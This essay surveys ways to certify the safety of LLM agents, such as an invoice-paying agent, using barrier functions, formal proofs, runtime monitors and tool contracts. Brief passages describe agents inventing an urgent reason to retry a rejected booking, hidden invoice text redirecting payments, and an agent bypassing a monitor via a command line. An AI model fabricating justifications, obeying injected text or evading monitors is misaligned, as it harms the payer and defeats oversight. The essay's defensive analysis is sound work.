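# Certifying the Safety of AI Agents in Digital Environments Without a Dynamics Model

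## What a dynamics model contributes to a safety proof, and what digital environments lack

A safety certificate is checkable evidence that a system will avoid the conditions its designers have ruled out. Control engineers build these certificates for robots, vehicles and industrial machinery, starting from a dynamics model, also called a plant model. The model describes, usually with equations, how the system's state changes after each command. Engineers can use it to show that no permitted sequence of commands ends in a collision or an overflow.

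The same need arises for AI agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in plain language, picks an action, reads the result and repeats until the job is done. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the language model as the controller and the software around it as the plant. The plant can be a mailbox, a website or a bank's servers, and the people who deploy the agent have no equations for it. Researchers have proposed five substitutes: explicit formal models of the environment, written specifications of its interface, learned world models (trained models that predict what the environment will return or become), sandboxes (isolated copies or imitations in which an agent can act without real effects), and transactions (groups of operations that take effect as a whole or not at all). A proof that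 uses a dynamics model shows what each substitute has to replace.

### The barrier condition

The *state* x is everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. The *action* u is what the controller chooses. The *transition function* f is the dynamics model in mathematical form. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). The *safe set* contains the states the designers accept. Engineers usually describe it with a function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, so h(x) measures the margin left before the system leaves the safe set.

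To keep a robot inside the free space around it, Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, require every action to satisfy

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

In words, one action may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one action that meets this condition.

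A short induction then shows that a system that starts safe stays safe. Suppose h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the controller meets the condition at every step. If h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at some step k, then (1 − γ)h(xₖ) ≥ 0 too, because 1 − γ is never negative. The next state is f(xₖ, uₖ), so

h(xₖ₊₁) = h(f(xₖ, uₖ)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ) ≥ 0.

Step 0 is safe, and safety at each step guarantees safety at the next, so every step is safe. Control theorists call a set *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that the margin can shrink no faster than the geometric sequence (1 − γ)ᵏh(x₀), which never falls below zero. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) includes a proof that a system outside the safe set moves back towards it, provided the controller can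 keep meeting the condition.

Take a water tank that holds 100 litres. The state x is the amount of water in it, the action u is the number of litres a pump adds in the next minute, and a drain removes 4 litres a minute. As long as there are 4 litres to drain, f(x, u) = x + u − 4. The margin is the room left below the brim, h(x) = 100 − x. Let γ be 0.5, so that one action may use up at most half of that room. At 60 litres the room is 40, and after the next minute at least 20 must remain: 100 − (60 + u − 4) ≥ 20, which gives u ≤ 24. If the pump always adds as much as the condition allows, the tank fills like this:

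| Minute | Water (litres) | Room left, h(x) | Least room allowed next | Most the pump may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The water approaches the brim but never passes it. With γ = 1 the pump could add 44 litres in the first minute and fill the tank, while with γ = 0.1 it could add only 8. A small γ is more cautious, but Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) warn in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* that it can leave the controller with no permitted action. For example, if the drain is closed and rain adds 3 litres a minute, a tank with 40 litres of room and γ = 0.05 may lose only 2 litres of that room in the first minute, so the condition fails even with the pump off.

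The proof depends on the equality h(xₖ₊₁) = h(f(xₖ, uₖ)). The left side is the margin the tank will actually have, and the right side is the margin the controller computed before acting. The two are equal only if f is correct. Suppose debris blocks the drain and nobody updates the model. At 90 litres, the controller allows 9 more and predicts a level of 95, but the tank reaches 99. The controller then measures one litre of room and allows another 4.5, because its model still includes a working drain. The tank reaches 103.5 litres and overflows, even though the inequality held each time the controller checked it.

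An imperfect model can still support a proof if its error has a known limit. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows how much safety margin the error can take away. If the predicted state is never further than e from the real one, and h changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, the margin can fall as low as −Le/γ. For the tank, L is 1, the blocked drain makes e equal to 4, and γ is 0.5, so the margin can fall to −8 litres and the designer has to treat 92 litres as the brim. This correction requires a way to measure the distance between states, which for the tank is the difference in litres.

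The controller must also know the state x. Zeng and colleagues assume a full measurement or estimate of it at every step, and a float in the tank provides one.

### An agent that pays invoices

An agent in a company's accounts department, for example, might read suppliers' invoices from email, look up each supplier's payment details on a web portal, and pay through the bank's API. The company has three rules: its account must keep at least €10,000, money must go only to the supplier's true account, and the agent must not pay the same invoice twice.

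A *tool call* is a request from the agent to outside software. A payment call, for example, consists of a tool name and arguments such as the amount, the account number and a reference. Kim and Kang (2026) observe in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that, in the protocol many agents use for tool calls, an ordinary call does not identify the version of the code that will answer it. The agent's *trace* is the ordered record of its calls and the results returned. *ToolSafe* (2026) represents such a history as a list of pairs, each containing an action and the observation that followed it.

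The three rules are *safety properties*, requirements that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines them so that a run that breaks one does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. A finite record is therefore enough to show a violation, if it contains the relevant facts. Proofs of safety properties use an invariance argument, as the induction for the tank did. "Every invoice eventually gets paid" is a *liveness* property in the paper's terms, not a safety property, because at any moment the payment may still come. An agent that does nothing satisfies all three of the company's rules, so a useful measure of an agent is its *safe success rate*, the share of tasks it completes correctly without breaking any rule.

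The first rule resembles the tank example. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies control engineers' vocabulary to language-model agents and gives a similar example, a shopping assistant whose margin is the bank balance minus the user's monthly cost of living. For the accounts department, h would be the balance minus €10,000. With €16,000 in the account, a payment of €4,200 cuts the margin from €6,000 to €1,800, and with γ = 1 the call passes. This calculation assumes that the balance is still what the agent last read, that the call only withdraws €4,200, and that nobody else moves money in or out of the account.

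### What is missing

**Hidden state.** The agent works from emails, web pages and replies to its calls. It cannot see the bank's ledger, queue of pending payments or fraud checks. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes a tool-using agent as a controlled process with separate rules for how the state changes and what the agent observes. What the agent observes can differ from the actual state without any warning. For example, a calendar service built for *Experience Rot* (2026) stores an event without its participants, and nothing in the reply indicates the omission. Similarly, a bank's reply of "accepted" could mean that the payment has gone out or that it is waiting for review. If the agent cannot tell which, it cannot compute h(x), so it cannot check the barrier condition even if f is known.

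The bank's system is a program, so it has a transition function, but outsiders cannot read the code. Where the source is open, part of that function can be recovered. Kim and Kang used the official source of several tool servers to derive summaries of what particular calls do, within limits they state. The company has only the documentation of the bank's interface, and such documentation often gives only field names and types. A *tool contract* would add a precondition that a call's inputs must meet and a postcondition that the provider promises for its result, but it would cover only single calls and not the rest of the bank. Pandya and colleagues avoid writing equations by training a guardrail on outcomes, but they need a simulator that reports those outcomes reliably, which they call an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

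**Other users** can change the state while the agent is deciding what to do. A colleague may pay the same invoice by hand while the agent is still reading it, or the supplier may change its bank details after the agent has looked them up. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* vulnerability, the term security engineers use for the same flaw in operating systems. The agent checks the state in one step and relies on it in a later one, but the state changes in between. The gap can last for seconds because the language model needs time to reason. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents and found the weakness to be widespread. They trace it to the web itself, which gives an outside program no standard way to freeze a page while the program decides what to do. Their remedy checks the page again just before the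 action, which narrows the gap to around a tenth of a second. For the proof, the difficulty is that the next state depends on xₖ, uₖ and whatever other users did in the meantime, and the dynamics model f has no argument for other users' actions.

**Changing versions.** The laws that govern a water tank do not change, but a software tool can behave differently from one version to the next. Kim and Kang found that asking GitHub's tool server to create a code repository, with only a name as an argument, produces a private repository in version 1.4.0 and a public one in version 1.3.0. In another case, the older release of a tool created a file in response to a call that the newer release rejected. The relevant description was the same in both releases, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to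 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. A certificate for the invoice agent would need some way to detect such changes, or it would end up applying only to software that is no longer running.

**Adversarial content.** The disturbances that engineers allow for, such as gusts of wind, do not target a controller's weakest point, but the author of an email can target an agent's. *A2AS* (2025), a framework for defending agents, describes a genuine-looking invoice with hidden text that leads an assistant to replace the supplier's account number with an attacker's. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated attack services against ten working open-source applications, including a banking assistant, and verified success rates between 21.0 and 25.4 percent. A barrier proof holds for any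 action that meets its condition, even if an attacker influenced the choice. It offers no protection when the attacker also supplies the facts from which the agent calculates h(x), such as which account belongs to the supplier.

**Digital states often have no natural distance between them.** An account number with one wrong digit belongs to a stranger, so an account can't be "nearly right". For the second rule, h can therefore take only two values, such as 0 when all payments so far went to the right place and −1 when one did not. The induction still works, but (1 − γ) times zero is zero for any γ, so the condition only requires the next state to be safe and gives no warning as the system approaches the edge. The allowance for model error, Le/γ, also disappears, because calculating it requires a measure of how far the prediction is from the truth. Amounts of money do have a distance, but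 it can be misleading. A bank may process €999 automatically and hold €1,000 for review, in which case a hundred successful payments just below €1,000 are no guide to what happens when a payment first reaches that amount.

### What is easier than in physics

An agent chooses from a list of actions, unlike a motor, which accepts any voltage in a range. Baheri and Wei tested their method on a small file system where the agent has six possible actions and the state is described by four yes-or-no facts. This gives 96 combinations, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Payment calls are harder to enumerate because amounts and account numbers vary almost without limit, so an engineer has to sort them into classes that matter for safety, such as whether an account is on the approved list.

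Software can also stop a tool call before it runs. A *runtime monitor* checks each proposed call against rules and blocks any that break them. A blocked call leaves the environment unchanged, and the agent can try something else. In Baheri and Wei's experiments, a small language model kept skipping a required confirmation. Once the monitor blocked the call, the model went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. Pausing the invoice agent usually causes a late payment at worst, but a moving car can't pause this way, and Pandya and colleagues stress that refusing to steer can itself cause a crash.

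Some digital state is easy to copy and restore. Zhou and colleagues restored an online shop's data from a snapshot between attacks, and they replaced Gmail with an emulator so that an email assistant could run without touching real mail. The accounts department could do the same with its mailbox and its own payment records, but it cannot restore the bank's ledger. Once the money has gone, the company can only ask for a refund, which is a *compensation*, a later action meant to offset an effect that nobody can roll back.

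### Three grades of assurance

A *guarantee* is a statement shown to hold for every behaviour that its stated assumptions cover, or with a stated probability. A *certificate* is the evidence for a guarantee that others can check. Claims about the safety of agents come in three grades, which differ in what could still go wrong if the claim is true.

A **proof under assumptions** guarantees a property in every case where its assumptions hold, and only in those cases. The tank cannot overflow if f is correct, the level reading is accurate and the pump responds correctly to commands. For the invoice agent, one could prove that the payments it submits in a day never total more than €5,000, assuming that every payment call passes through a monitor that keeps a correct running total. This proof needs no model of the bank, but without one it cannot establish where the money ends up.

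A **probabilistic bound** caps the chance of harm. Cosner and colleagues derive one for systems subject to random disturbances. In a simple case of their theorem, where h never exceeds M and the barrier condition holds on average, the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most 1 − (h(x₀)/M)(1 − γ)ᴷ. For a tank with 90 of its 100 litres free, the bound over ten steps with γ = 0.01 is about 19 percent. The bound must rise with every further step, because a disturbance with no upper limit will eventually be large enough to push the system out of the safe set.

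Baheri and Wei use logs of ordinary operation, rather than equations, to bound the risk from software agents. In a test world where they could calculate the true risk, 12,000 logged episodes gave a certified ceiling of 7.2 percent, while the true worst case was 0.9 percent. The ceiling applies to any language model behind their filter, so a company can replace the model without redoing the calculation. The bound assumes that engineers have listed every possible outcome of each call, and that the yes-or-no facts they chose capture everything in the history that helps predict what comes next. Engineers can't confirm the second assumption from logs, although logs can reveal when it fails.

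A **test record** lists what happened in trials. In another experiment, the same filter kept seven controllers, six of them language models, free of unsafe outcomes in all 1,050 episodes. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and with no failures in 150, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month, with one episode per invoice, could make 20 bad payments a month. The 2 percent limit also assumes that future invoices resemble those in the trials, and a fraudster has an incentive to send one that does not.

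## The case for an explicit formal model of the environment

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI system and that developers need a mathematical model of its environment. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also draw a comparison with bridges, since about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but failures fell to less than 0.4 percent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

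Their proposal has three parts: a *world model*, which is their term for a dynamics model; a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can check an agent's output without insight into the neural network behind it, so the guarantee does not depend on how developers trained the agent.

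Without a model of the environment, a verifier can check only how an agent's outputs relate to its inputs, for example whether the invoice agent keeps its payments within the €5,000 daily limit. Verifying claims about outcomes, such as whether the money reaches the supplier, requires a model.

### Allowing for more than can happen

The model can be imprecise as long as it is cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to *conservatively overapproximate* the relevant effects where feasible, which means that it includes everything that can really happen and possibly more. Such a model gives a set of possible next states, rather than the single next level that the water tank's controller predicted.

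Let R be the set of states that can really follow an action, M the set that the model allows, and S the set of safe states. If R lies inside M, and M lies inside S, then R lies inside S. The verifier checks that M lies inside S. The guarantee depends on the assumption that R lies inside M.

Suppose the company's account holds €16,000 and must keep at least €10,000. The company assumes that the bank charges at most €30 per payment and that a colleague may withdraw up to €1,000 before the payment goes through. The bank may also hold the payment for review. If the agent asks to pay €4,200, the next balance could be anything from €10,770 to €16,000. Every amount in that range is above the €10,000 minimum, so the call is safe, and nobody has to predict the exact balance.

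If the agent asks to pay €5,000, the range starts at €9,970 and the verifier refuses. The colleague will probably withdraw nothing, so the refusal is probably unnecessary. An overapproximating model blocks some harmless actions, and the wider its ranges, the more it blocks. But ranges that are too narrow invalidate the guarantee. A payment of €4,950 passes with €20 to spare, yet if the bank charges €60 and the colleague withdraws the full €1,000, the balance falls to €9,990.

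Sets do not require a distance between states, so the method also works for states such as permissions and account numbers. A single model can cover both of Kim and Kang's versions of GitHub's tool server, one of which creates public repositories by default, if it gives the result as "public or private". Under that model, an agent that must keep its code private cannot rely on the default.

Uncertainty about the model makes the guarantee uncertain too. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that minimum is about 90 percent for 100 payments and 37 percent for 1,000. The proof does not supply ε, so the company has to estimate it separately.

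### Code as an exact model

For digital environments, the strongest reason to favour explicit models is that anyone who has a program's code and a formal semantics for its language already has an exact dynamics model. An engineer modelling a drain has to measure it and write an equation that approximates it, whereas a program's code already determines what the program does next. A *formal semantics* defines mathematically what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The state x is then the contents of memory, the action u is an input, and the code determines f.

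Some widely used systems already have formal semantics. For RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out, the semantics are written in a special-purpose language named Sail and maintained by a dedicated task group. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, describes proofs that compare parts of another system with this definition. Such a proof still depends on unproven assumptions, including that the software correctly translates the definition from Sail into the language of the proof.

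To see how a proof about code works, consider a bank so small that one function moves all its money:

```
def transfer(balance, a, b, amount):
    if a == b or amount <= 0 or balance[a] < amount: return
    new_a, new_b = balance[a] - amount, balance[b] + amount
    balance[a] = new_a
    balance[b] = new_b
```

Line 2 rejects invalid requests, line 3 computes the two new balances, and lines 4 and 5 store them. The property to prove is that the total of all balances never changes. This is an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after every call. Let T be the total before the call, m the amount, and A and B the balances of accounts a and b.

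1. If any condition in line 2 applies, the function returns without storing anything, and the total is still T.
2. Otherwise a and b are different accounts, m is positive, and A is at least m. Line 3 computes A − m and B + m but does not store them yet, so the total is still T.
3. Line 4 replaces A with A − m. The total is now T − m.
4. Line 5 stores B + m in account b. That account still held B, because line 4 wrote to a different one. The total is T − m + m = T.

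Every path through the function ends with the total at T. The total therefore stays at T after any number of calls, by the same kind of induction as for the water tank.

Step 4 works only because a and b are different. Without the check `a == b` in line 2, a customer with €100 could transfer €40 to the same account. Line 4 would store €60, then line 5 would overwrite it with €140, so the customer would gain €40. Tests that always use two different accounts would miss this bug, but the proof would fail at step 4.

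The proof covers every amount and every pair of accounts, but it establishes only this one invariant, which would also hold if the money went to a thief. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. The four steps also assume that arithmetic is exact and that no other program changes the balances during the call.

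For larger programs, engineers use a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq, which is software that checks every step of a proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs even though they make mistakes, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker can be small enough for people to examine it instead of the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues cite one with a few hundred lines of code.

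### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The main practical objection to such proofs used to be the labour they required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that formal verification has historically taken years of expert effort. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

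The researchers started from the *fuzz tests* that all 123 libraries already had in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. These tests run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. A fuzz test can show that no input tried so far has crashed the program. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover every possible input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's core checked them.

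The work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. That is far more than a team of people could write in that time. The proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions runs to some 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

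Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in which certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory reserved for them. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. This is a stronger kind of result because it covers what the code computes as well as whether it crashes.

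Anthropic states the limits of these guarantees. The model treats each program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and an idealised version of Linux. It leaves out libraries that load while a program is running, and faulty hardware. The theorems cover only the chosen entry points, so a library may still have bugs elsewhere. Claude found no proof for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

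*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains the researchers' reason for choosing compiled code. A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, the program that translates the code into processor instructions, and compilers have many bugs. Such a proof also requires a separate semantics for each programming language, whereas compiled programs all use the instructions of the same processor. Keles warns that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, and would like engineers to name the property they verified whenever they call software "formally verified".

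Other teams have since reached the same level of detail. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to processor instructions. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

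Software with a correctness proof can still fail in parts that the proof does not cover. In a test described on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent attacked a compression program that had been proved in Lean to decompress any data under a gigabyte back to exactly the original. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the agent did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

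If an agent opens email attachments with a library proven not to crash, a malformed invoice cannot exploit a memory error in the code the proof covers. The proof does not protect against text hidden in the same invoice to manipulate the agent.

### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, led the programme at first, and his co-author Nora Ammann leads it now. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original plan from early 2024, which was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets an AI's decisions take effect only once a verifier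 has approved them.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to create. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and widened their scope from the control of physical machinery to software, hardware and systems of several agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

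The October 2026 proofs support his forecast, since Claude is a general-purpose model and did the work in weeks.

The second reason for the change, given in the May 2026 thesis, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where much of the environment is code. ARIA has given up its most ambitious goal, a consensus that powerful AI must pass through a gatekeeper, but neither reason for the change is a finding that formal models of the environment don't work. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, what people still have to take on trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to examine carefully.

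### Services with closed code

The company can prove properties of its own payment software, for example that the software never submits the same invoice number twice. It can write a model of the bank's system from the documentation, but then it has to assume that the model covers everything the system can do.

The most cautious model allows the bank to do anything with a request. This model cannot be wrong, and it still supports proofs about what the agent submits. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in every possible world at the top of their scale of safety. But the company cannot prove anything about where its money ends up without assuming more about the bank, because the model allows the bank to send the money to a stranger.

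The bank could instead verify its own code and give its customers the certificate. Ammann lists this among the problems that need further work. Customers would need good reason to believe that the proof applies to the software the bank actually runs, and the bank may not want to reveal its code. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a statement without revealing anything else, could help keep the code private. The bank would also have to renew the certificate whenever it changed the software.

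### Many programs at once

The proof for `transfer` assumed that nothing else changes the balances during a call. Suppose account a holds €100, accounts b and c are empty, and two requests arrive at the same moment, one to send €60 to b and one to send €60 to c. Each request starts a copy of the function. Both copies read a balance of €100, find it sufficient, and calculate that €40 will remain. When they finish, a holds €40 and b and c hold €60 each. The total has risen from €100 to €160, although each copy followed the code exactly.

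A proof for programs that run side by side has to cover every order in which their steps can occur. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.5 trillion. Engineers avoid checking each order by looking for an invariant that every step of every program preserves. Ammann acknowledges that directly proving that a complex system of this kind keeps its invariants in every order may be intractable. ARIA is therefore also pursuing certificates that an AI system finds by search and a small program can check with little computation.

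Within one database, a lock can make the second request wait until the first has finished, which restores the assumption of the original proof. The invoice agent works across a mailbox, a supplier's portal and a bank, and no lock covers all three. Dalrymple and colleagues favour building proofs from separate proofs about each component. They note that some components have no specification, and suggest inferring contracts between components automatically.

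### What Rice's theorem forbids

Even with all the code available, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever overdraw an account. Suppose a checker could. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, without access to the account, and then overdraws the account. The new program overdraws the account exactly when P stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

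Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about a particular one, as the four steps for `transfer` show. A verifier can also get around the theorem by answering "don't know" in difficult cases, which a cautious company would treat as a refusal. The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. With a fixed memory and inputs under 64 MB, as in Anthropic's model, a program has a finite number of states, so a computer could in principle check them all. In practice there are far too many to check one by one, and a proof is the only way to cover them.

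Agents that write their own code can also supply the proof that it is safe. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple suggests asking AI models for code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program then checks. The checker only has to follow the proof and reject the code if a step is wrong, so it does not have to work out for itself whether arbitrary code is safe.

### People

People, such as the colleague who withdraws money or the supplier who sends the invoice, have no source code to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead. The model lists the actions a person might take, without probabilities, and the proof must hold for every action, as in the earlier example of the colleague who may withdraw up to €1,000. This works well when software enforces the limit, because the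 list of possible actions then comes from code.

The method helps less when safety depends on someone's judgement. Suppose a colleague has to approve every new supplier account. If the model allows for careless approvals, the company cannot prove that money goes only to genuine accounts. It can prove this if the model assumes that the colleague never makes a mistake, but a fraudster could still steal money by deceiving the colleague. Specifications also become harder to write as software gets closer to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and the user interface to the seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

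Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply, in part, that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would need to plan reliably, and if reliable planning is possible, accurate models should be too. This reply is barely relevant to the invoice agent, which can do harm without planning, by copying a wrong account number from an email. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit. This argument does apply to the invoice agent, because if the proof assumes that a colleague phones each new supplier to confirm the account number, the company can check whether anyone makes those calls.

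## The case for specifying the interface: contracts and rules on tool calls

A company can forbid its invoice agent from paying any account number that did not come from the supplier's portal, and enforce this rule without knowing how the bank's software works. A runtime monitor checks the number in each proposed payment against the portal results already in the trace and blocks the call if there is no match. Engineers who take this approach specify which calls the agent may make, in what order and with which arguments, instead of describing what the environment does.

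The guarantee follows by induction, as it did for the water tank. Suppose the empty trace satisfies the rules, and the monitor lets a call through only if the trace with that call added still satisfies them. Then the trace satisfies the rules after every call. The tank's controller needed the transition function f to predict the next state, but the monitor needs only the old trace and the proposed call, both of which it has. The bank's reply enters the trace after this check, so the argument covers only rules that no reply can break.

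### What a monitor can enforce

Fifteen years after his paper with Alpern on safety and liveness, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping a program that is about to break one. Such a monitor sees the steps so far. It has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done with other inputs. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

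- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs.
- Once a run has broken it, no continuation can repair the damage. Otherwise the program could stop before the repair, and the monitor would have let a violation stand.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property, so no monitor of this type can enforce anything else.

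Schneider describes the monitor as an automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The accounts department might similarly forbid the agent to send email outside the company after it opens the payroll file. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything. Opening the payroll file moves it to a second state, which permits everything except outside email. The monitor only has to store whether the agent has opened the file, and it doesn't need a model of the mail server.

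A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a rule like "every approved invoice eventually gets paid", because the rule requires an action to occur. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can comply with that restriction by doing nothing.

Adding a deadline to an obligation does not let a monitor enforce it. "Pay within 30 days" is a safety property, since a late payment is a definite violation on day 31, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking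 logins once it observes the failure. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After the third tick the delivery could still arrive in time, so the monitor has no reason to intervene, and it cannot prevent the fourth tick, when the delivery becomes late.

This distinction changes the company's three rules. A monitor on the agent cannot guarantee that the account keeps €10,000, because it cannot block a colleague's withdrawal. It can enforce a weaker rule, that the agent never submits a payment that would leave less than €10,000 according to the last balance it read. "Pay only the supplier's true account" becomes "pay only the account number that the portal returned". "Never pay an invoice twice" becomes "never submit two payments with the same invoice number", though a colleague could still pay the invoice by hand.

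A monitor that can insert actions and hold them back can enforce more than one that can only block. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. For example, if the agent has to close its session with the bank before it finishes, the monitor can insert the missing call when the agent tries to finish. The theory assumes that an inserted action always happens, but a real bank can reject the call or fail to answer, so the monitor can guarantee only the attempt.

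All these results assume that the monitor observes every relevant action. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that the rule has to cover them all. An agent with access to a command line could contact the bank's API directly and bypass a monitor that watches only the payment tool. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor's records.

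### Interface descriptions and contracts

Many web services publish a machine-readable description of their interface, often in a standard format called OpenAPI. The description lists the available operations, the fields that each one accepts and the type of each field. A tool contract adds conditions on the values and a promise about the result. A rule on the trace connects one call to others. For a payment tool, they might look like this:

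| | What it states | A call it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Interface description | The amount is a number; the account and the invoice number are text | A payment of "four thousand" |
| Tool contract | The amount is above zero and at most €5,000; a successful call returns a payment ID | A payment of €50,000 |
| Rule on the trace | The account matches the portal's answer for this supplier; no earlier payment has the same invoice number | A second payment of one invoice |

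The first two overlap, because OpenAPI can also limit the range of a number. But a type check cannot establish whether a well-formed call is appropriate. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) gives an example from a travel-booking test. The company's manual allowed business class on short flights only for urgent reasons, and the user had given none. When the booking tool rejected a business-class request, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried again. Progent, an existing guard, had generated a rule that the travel class must be economy, business or first, so it stopped neither the original request nor the retry with an invented reason.

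### Soteria: proving a plan before the first call

A monitor that only blocks tool calls can leave a task half finished. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan first, and a program checks the whole plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool.

The preparation happens once for each type of work. A language model drafts tool contracts and rules from the company's policy document, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total. Each rule is a logical formula about the trace. An airline's rule that nobody may cancel a reservation after flying part of it becomes

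∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

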